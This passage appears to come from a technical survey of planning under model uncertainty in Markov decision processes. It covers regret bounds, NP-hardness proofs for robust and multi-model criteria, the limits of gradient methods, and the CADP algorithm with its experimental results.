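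In experiments, the adaptive method had lower regret than posterior sampling, which draws one model from the posterior in each round and plans as if it were true. This held on a river-swimming task that rewards persistent exploration and on a frozen-lake task with a dangerous shortcut. In the ten-state river, fixed levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all left the planner near its starting point, far from the large reward at the other end. On the lake, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 was sometimes worse than 0.3, so too much caution can worsen results even where exploration is dangerous. These problems were small, with at most 16 states, although Song and colleagues also tried an extension to continuous states.

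Averaging regret over the prior can hide a small chance of very slow learning. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, instead study the average regret in the worst fraction δ of cases. They ask how low the best algorithm can keep it under the least favourable prior. Over K episodes of H steps, with three states and A actions, their upper and lower bounds grow as

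H √(AK) · log(1/δ) and H √( AK · log(1/δ) ),

apart from other logarithmic factors. The bounds therefore agree on the effect of H, A and K, and leave open a factor of √(log(1/δ)).

The upper bound comes from an algorithm that uses no prior and is designed to be optimistic about actions it has rarely tried. Protecting against high regret therefore does not require pessimism about returns, since an agent that avoids uncertain actions may never find the best one. But the bound's constants are so large that, with ten steps per episode, three states, two actions and δ = 0.10, it exceeds the largest possible regret for more than a billion episodes. It also covers only cumulative regret, so it does not limit the harm from any single episode.

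### Does the unknown model stay fixed?

Since the mean has a Bellman equation only under resampled uncertainty, resampling would be a convenient assumption if it described real problems well.

The static assumption usually suits a planner who has estimated one system from data, such as a machine with an unknown defect. Under resampling, the planner could not learn about the defect. The mean criterion would also no longer involve epistemic uncertainty, because a planner who knows the distribution of the fresh draws faces only randomness. The Bellman equation for the mean would then be that of the average model.

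In other systems the probabilities do change, because a clinic sees a new patient each time or traffic differs from day to day. Data from many days then show how they vary between days. A planner who assumed one fixed model would conclude from a bad morning that every later day would be bad. Resampling also leads to simpler policies for the mean, because a stationary policy is enough and a clinic can print it as a table.

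Many problems combine a static unknown with variation over time. For example, a planner may not know a road's typical traffic level, and traffic also varies daily around that level. The planner can include the daily variation in the transition probabilities and treat the typical level as a static unknown. Past data can help separate the two. If a transition has a fixed probability of 0.7, its frequency in independent batches of 100 observations should have a standard deviation of about 0.046. A much larger spread suggests that the probability is changing.

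Whether the model is static or resampled at every step matters most when the system keeps returning to the same uncertain transitions. A worst-case planner with a convex rectangular set gets the same optimal value either way. For the other criteria, a planner who believes the model is static can still assume resampling to make the calculation manageable. The nested quantile does this by treating the model as if it were redrawn at every step. With the stricter level, its guarantee still holds for a single model that never changes, but the guaranteed return may be far below what the policy would actually achieve.

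## How hard the exact problems are

Finding the exact optimum of one of these criteria, rather than a state-by-state approximation, is usually NP-hard. Delage and Mannor proved this for the percentile criterion with general uncertainty. For multi-model MDPs, which ask for the policy with the best average return over several weighted models, Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021), in *Policy Based Branch and Bound*, credit Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch with the proof for infinite-horizon problems. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, proved it for finite-horizon problems. Lobo and colleagues showed that the soft-robust criterion is hard to optimize by setting λ = 0, which leaves only the mean. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, studied the worst case over a non-rectangular set.

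| Exact problem | Policies for which it is NP-hard |
|---|---|
| Percentile criterion, general uncertainty | Stationary |
| Multi-model MDP, no fixed end | Stationary, randomised or deterministic |
| Multi-model MDP, fixed number of steps | Markov, deterministic |
| Soft-robust criterion | Stationary, randomised or deterministic |
| Worst case over a non-rectangular set | History-dependent and Markov |

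A hardness result for one class of policies need not hold for a larger class, because allowing more policies can make the best one easier to find.

### Evaluating a single policy

With a non-rectangular set, even the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard to compute. Grand-Clément proves this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start. Each point becomes a state with only one action, and the reward is 1 in the starting state and 0 elsewhere. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities along the network's links, as long as the probabilities into each state also add up to one. This condition makes the set non-rectangular, because the probabilities out of one state restrict those out of the others.

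The adversary tries to keep the system away from the start. Under the condition on incoming probabilities, the system takes at most n steps on average to get back to the start, where n is the number of states, so the policy's return is at least 1 / (1 − γⁿ). The adversary achieves this minimum only if the system gets back after exactly n steps every time, which requires a Hamiltonian cycle. With four states and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.91 if the network has such a cycle and higher if it does not.

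Mannor and colleagues study non-rectangular sets because a rectangular set lets every state take its worst parameters at once, which rarely happens in practice. They allow the parameters of at most D states to deviate from their estimates. If each of 50 states deviates independently with probability 0.05, their bound implies that no more than six deviate, with probability at least 90 per cent. Planning for any six states to deviate then gives a 90 per cent guarantee without assuming that all 50 do.

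Finding the best policy for this set is NP-hard, even when each state's parameters can vary only along a line segment. The problem is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain, or if the adversary may deviate at no more than D steps and the planner sees each deviation afterwards. In the second case, the planner can add the number of remaining deviations to the state and work backwards from the last step.

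### Dividing costs between two models

With a finite list of models, the planner can easily evaluate a policy by computing its return under each model and taking the lowest. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proves that finding the best policy can still be NP-hard with only two models. The proof uses the set partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums.

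In an example with weights 3, 1, 2 and 2, the planner makes four choices in turn, each in its own state, between actions a and b. Under model 1, action a incurs a loss equal to the current weight and b incurs none. Under model 2, the two losses are swapped.

| Choices | Cost under model 1 | Cost under model 2 | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, a, a | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| a, b, a, b | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| a, a, b, b | 4 | 4 | 4 |

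Whatever the planner chooses, each weight counts under exactly one of the models, so the two totals add up to 8 and the larger total is at least 4. It equals 4 exactly when the choices split the weights evenly. The weights 5, 1, 1 and 1 also add up to 8 but have no even split, and the planner can't get the larger total below 5. A fast method for finding the best deterministic Markov policy would therefore quickly solve the set partition problem, which is NP-hard.

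Randomising makes this instance easy. If the planner tosses a fair coin before each choice, the expected cost is 4 under both models, whether or not the weights split evenly. Li therefore adds a penalty for randomising. At each step, the action whose cost was the weight now leads to a costly state, where the planner incurs the weight as a cost and chooses between a and b again. Repeating the action that led there adds a further cost of 1, which the planner can avoid by switching.

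A Markov policy cannot remember which action led to the costly state. Let x be the probability of a at the first choice, y the probability of a in the costly state, and w the weight. The expected costs of the step are x(w + y) under model 1 and (1 − x)(w + 1 − y) under model 2. They add up to

w + xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

The last two terms vanish only if the planner always takes a first and b second, or always b first and a second. Tossing a coin at every choice now gives a total of 5 under each model instead of 4. The worst total can again be 4 only if the weights split evenly, so the problem is NP-hard for randomised Markov policies too. Li notes that both instances extend to discounted problems without a fixed end.

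The proof concerns the exact optimum. With the weights 5, 1, 1 and 1, a randomised policy can reduce the worst total to 4.09, and a planner might not care about the 0.09 above 4. Set partition is also hard only when the weights are very large. Otherwise, a planner can solve it by tabulating all the sums that the first few weights can form, adding one weight at a time. This takes time proportional to the number of weights times their total, which is at most ten million steps for 100 weights below 1,000. Li's reduction therefore establishes hardness only for costs with many digits, which are far more precise than estimates from data.

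### From the worst case to the other criteria

The same instances show that the percentile criterion is hard. Suppose the two models are equally likely and δ is below one half. A return level counts towards the VaR only if the policy reaches it with probability above one half, so the policy must reach it under both models. The policy's VaR is therefore the lower of its two returns. The CVaR is the same, because the worst fraction δ lies entirely within the worse model's probability. With costs treated as negative returns, the choices a, b, a, b have returns of −5 and −3, so their VaR and CVaR are both −5 at δ = 0.10.

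A similar argument shows that the soft-robust criterion is hard for every λ above zero. In the instance without penalties, every policy has an average cost of 4, so only the CVaR distinguishes policies. With penalties, the average cost is 4 plus half the extra terms. The weighted sum of mean and CVaR can therefore equal 4 only if the weights split evenly. At λ = 0 these instances are trivial, and the hardness comes from problems with more models, as in the proof by Lobo and colleagues.

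### Policies that remember

Li's instances are easy for a planner that can remember what happened earlier. The planner learns which model it faces by seeing whether its first action leads to a cost, and can then always take the zero-cost action. If it chooses the first action by tossing a coin, its expected cost is 1.5 under either model, compared with 4 for the best Markov policy. Li considers only Markov policies because the description of a history-dependent policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

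Raskin (2026), in *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, surveys what is known about history-dependent policies when the list of models is finite. Deciding whether a single policy can reach a target with probability one under every model is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and at least as hard as any problem in NP. But if the number of models is fixed, it can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states.

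The planner can answer this question by tracking which models remain possible. Some transitions can happen only under certain models, so observing one rules out the other models. Two models give only three possible sets to track, but 20 give about a million. Memory thus changes which problems are hard, since Li's problem is NP-hard for Markov policies even with two models.

Less is known about the highest probability of reaching a target when certainty is impossible. Raskin knows of no proof that any algorithm can decide whether this probability, in the worst case or on average over the models, is at least a given number. One difficulty is that, without discounting, the planner may benefit from observing for longer and longer before committing to an action. The best policy may then need unlimited memory, or may not exist.

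Fixing the number of steps removes this difficulty. Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, proved that the worst-case problem is PSPACE-complete when the planner sees the state only partially. Their upper bound also covers fully observed states, which are a special case. Their lower bound does not carry over, because partial observation makes the problem that hard even with one model. The exact worst case over a finite list of models can therefore be computed with a polynomial amount of memory, although the computation may take exponential time.

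Their proof shows that with n models the planner never needs to mix more than n deterministic policies. In Li's instance, two are enough. One starts with a, the other with b, and both take the free action afterwards. The planner tosses a coin once to choose between them. Brice and colleagues' algorithm builds each deterministic policy one action at a time and stores only its expected rewards under each model.

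The same approach gives near-optimal policies for discounted problems. Grand-Clément points out that the planner can follow a history-dependent policy for a limited time and then switch to any stationary one. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after the first 44 steps together add less than 0.1 to the discounted return. For the average return over two models, the planner can also solve the Bayes-adaptive MDP approximately, since the posterior is a single number. With n models the posterior takes n − 1 numbers, so this quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

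### Approximate solutions

An optimal policy may require irrational probabilities. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example with simple inputs in which the best stationary policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. In practice, planners look for a policy whose value is within some tolerance of the best.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, proved that this can be NP-hard too, for stationary policies and a finite list of models. They start from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. From the formula, they build an instance with one model for each clause.

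1. From the start, the model for a clause leads to that clause's state.
2. The planner picks one of the clause's three conditions and moves to the state for its variable.
3. There the planner chooses true or false. If this choice meets the condition, there is no further cost. Otherwise, the cost is 1 at every later step.

A stationary policy must treat a variable in the same way whichever clause led to it. If some assignment satisfies the formula, a policy that follows it has no cost under any model. If none does, then for every policy there is at least one clause whose three conditions each fail with probability at least one half. The worst-case cost is then at least

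0.5 γ³ / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 this is 3.6, while total costs can range from 0 to 10. A fast method that always came closer than this to the optimum would solve 3-SAT. Tossing a coin for every variable gives a worst-case cost of exactly this size, so unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, no fast method can be relied on to beat coin-tossing in the hardest instances.

Earlier results had left this open. Some concerned only exact optima, and others relied on policy evaluation being hard, whereas here it is easy. Mannor and colleagues had claimed that approximation is hard for general sets, but Kitamura and colleagues report that the proof is not publicly available.

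The number of models in this proof grows with the formula, so the proof does not show that approximation is hard with two models. It also does not show that the percentile criterion is hard at a fixed δ such as 0.10, because the percentile equals the worst case only when every model has a weight above δ, which is impossible with many models. Memory would again make the instance easy, because a planner who remembered the clause could always choose the value that satisfies it.

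Kitamura and colleagues adapted the proof to problems in which a policy must keep several costs within limits. Deciding whether any stationary policy meets all the limits in the worst case is NP-hard, even if the transition probabilities vary independently for each state and action.

### Where gradient methods stop

Gradient methods are attractive for finite lists of models because the planner can quickly compute a policy's worst-case cost and its gradient. Several papers claimed that these methods reach a near-optimal policy within a reasonable number of steps for general uncertainty sets. Kitamura and colleagues show that these claims are wrong and identify the errors in two of the proofs, one of them from an earlier paper by Kitamura and others.

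Li had already found a two-step problem with two models in which a gradient method can get stuck. Let p be the probability of taking the second action at the first step. If the planner responds as well as possible at the next step, the worst-case cost is

min( p, 1 − 2p ).

The cost is 0 at p = 0, rises to ⅓ at p = ⅓ and then falls to −1 at p = 1. A method that starts at p = 0 and takes only small steps that lower the cost stays there, although the best policy is at p = 1.

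The example in Kitamura and colleagues has two ordinary states and a third state that costs 1. One ordinary state is safe and the other is risky, and which is which depends on the model. Action 2 is harmless in the safe state but leads from the risky state to the costly one. Action 1 leads to the risky state and keeps the system there at no cost. Always taking action 1 has a worst-case cost of 0.1, which comes entirely from a 10 per cent chance of starting in the costly state. Always taking action 2 has a worst-case cost of 0.505.

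A planner who always takes action 2 cannot reach the better policy gradually. If the planner takes action 1 only occasionally, the system moves from the safe state to the risky one, where the planner will probably take action 2 and incur the cost. With γ = 0.9, choosing each action half the time raises the worst-case cost to about 1.94. Kitamura and colleagues proved that gradient descent with small enough steps stays close to the policy that always takes action 2.

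They also give two conditions under which gradient methods do work. One is that every policy has a unique worst-case transition model, which is automatically true if only the costs are uncertain. The other is that every policy has a worst-case model that gives the highest cost for every state and action at once. This holds when the adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. It is still unknown whether gradient methods always work when the adversary can choose separately only for each state.

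Assuming that every policy has a unique worst-case model does not help a planner with a finite list of models. Li proved that, for such a list, this assumption forces the worst-case model to be the same for all policies, so the problem is an ordinary MDP. Even where the conditions hold, the bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ)¹⁸. At γ = 0.9 this factor alone is 10¹⁸, so the bound is of little use for estimating practical running times.

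### Coordinate ascent for multi-model problems

*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024) introduces CADP, a method that usually finds Markov policies with a good average return over several models. It improves on an earlier method, WSU, which works backwards from the last step and chooses the action in each state with the highest average value under the models' initial weights.

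Those weights ignore what the planner can infer from being in the state. Suppose two models are equally likely, and the current policy reaches a state with probability 0.9 under model 1 and 0.1 under model 2. One action is worth 4 under model 1 and 0 under model 2, while another is worth 0 under model 1 and 6 under model 2. WSU chooses the second action because its average is 3 and the first action's is 2. But reaching the state makes model 1 nine times as likely as model 2, so the first action is better, with an average of 3.6 compared with 0.6.

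CADP chooses the action a that maximises

Σₘ bₘ(s, t) · qₘ(s, a, t),

where bₘ(s, t) is the probability that model m is true and the current policy is in state s at step t. The term qₘ is the value of taking the action under model m and following the updated policy afterwards. In the example, the weights are 0.45 and 0.05, so the two actions score 1.8 and 0.3. The method computes the weights by moving forwards through the steps, updates the policy by moving backwards, and repeats until the average return stops improving.

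No round lowers the average return over the models, so the method always stops. It may stop at a policy that no change of action in a single state can improve, even though changing the actions in two states together would help. With several models, unlike in an ordinary MDP, the best action at a later step depends on earlier choices, because those choices affect which models are likely when the system reaches that step.

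Su and Petrik tested CADP on five problems, using one sample of models to compute the policies and another from the same posterior to evaluate them. The table gives average returns over 50 steps, except for HIV treatment, where it gives returns over 15 steps, in thousands. The last row gives the average return of a planner who knows the true model.

| Method | River | Pests | Pests, small | Inventory | HIV |
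|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADP | 204 | −361 | −1,067 | 323 | 42 |
| WSU | 203 | −542 | −1,915 | 323 | 42 |
| Average model | 201 | −704 | −2,147 | 323 | 42 |
| Posterior sampling | 167 | −1,761 | −2,857 | 327 | −1 |
| True model known | 210 | −168 | −882 | 332 | 53 |

CADP's advantage is large in the two pest-control problems and negligible in the other three. On the smaller pest problem, it reached almost the same return from three different starting policies, including a random one. It took 5.4 minutes on that problem, compared with 0.95 for WSU and 0.36 for planning with the average model. On the larger pest problem, it took 70 minutes, compared with 28 for planning with the average model.

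Posterior sampling, which learns as it acts, did best on the inventory problem but much worse elsewhere. Su and Petrik also tried two general solvers that compute history-dependent policies for partially observed problems. Neither finished within 15 hours on the pest or inventory problems, and both had lower returns than CADP on the other two.

Su and Petrik proved that in some problems the gap between the best Markov policy and the best history-dependent policy grows in proportion to the number of steps. Li's instance without penalties shows why. If all the weights are 2 and the models are equally likely, every Markov policy has an average cost of 1 per choice, while a planner who learns from the first choice has an average cost of 1 in total.

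### Problems of ordinary size

NP-hardness concerns only the hardest instances, so a particular maintenance or treatment problem may still be manageable. The larger pest problem, with 51 states and 5 actions, has about 4 × 10³⁵ deterministic stationary policies, but a planner does not need to try them all to find a good one.

Exact methods for small problems include Lobo and colleagues' mixed-integer program and Ahluwalia and colleagues' branch-and-bound search, which discards whole groups of policies that provably don't contain the best one. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2021) provides others. The number of models can be small in practice. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton applied their methods to blood pressure and cholesterol treatment, where the models came from conflicting published studies of cardiovascular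 risk.

For larger problems, a planner can bound how far a policy's return is from the best possible without finding the best policy. Value iteration quickly finds the optimal policy for each model, and no other policy can do better under that model. The average of these optimal returns is therefore an upper limit on the average return of any policy, including history-dependent ones. On Su and Petrik's test models, this limit is 210 for the river problem and 332 for inventory, so CADP's policies are within 3 per cent of the best possible. For the larger pest problem, the limit is −168 and CADP's return is −361. The difference could be due to the algorithm, the restriction to Markov policies or uncertainty that no policy could overcome.

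The same calculation works for the other criteria. The planner finds the optimal return under each model and applies the VaR, the CVaR or the soft-robust score to those returns. None of these measures falls when the return rises under every model, so the result is an upper bound on the score of any policy. If a policy's score is close to this bound, a better algorithm can improve it only slightly.
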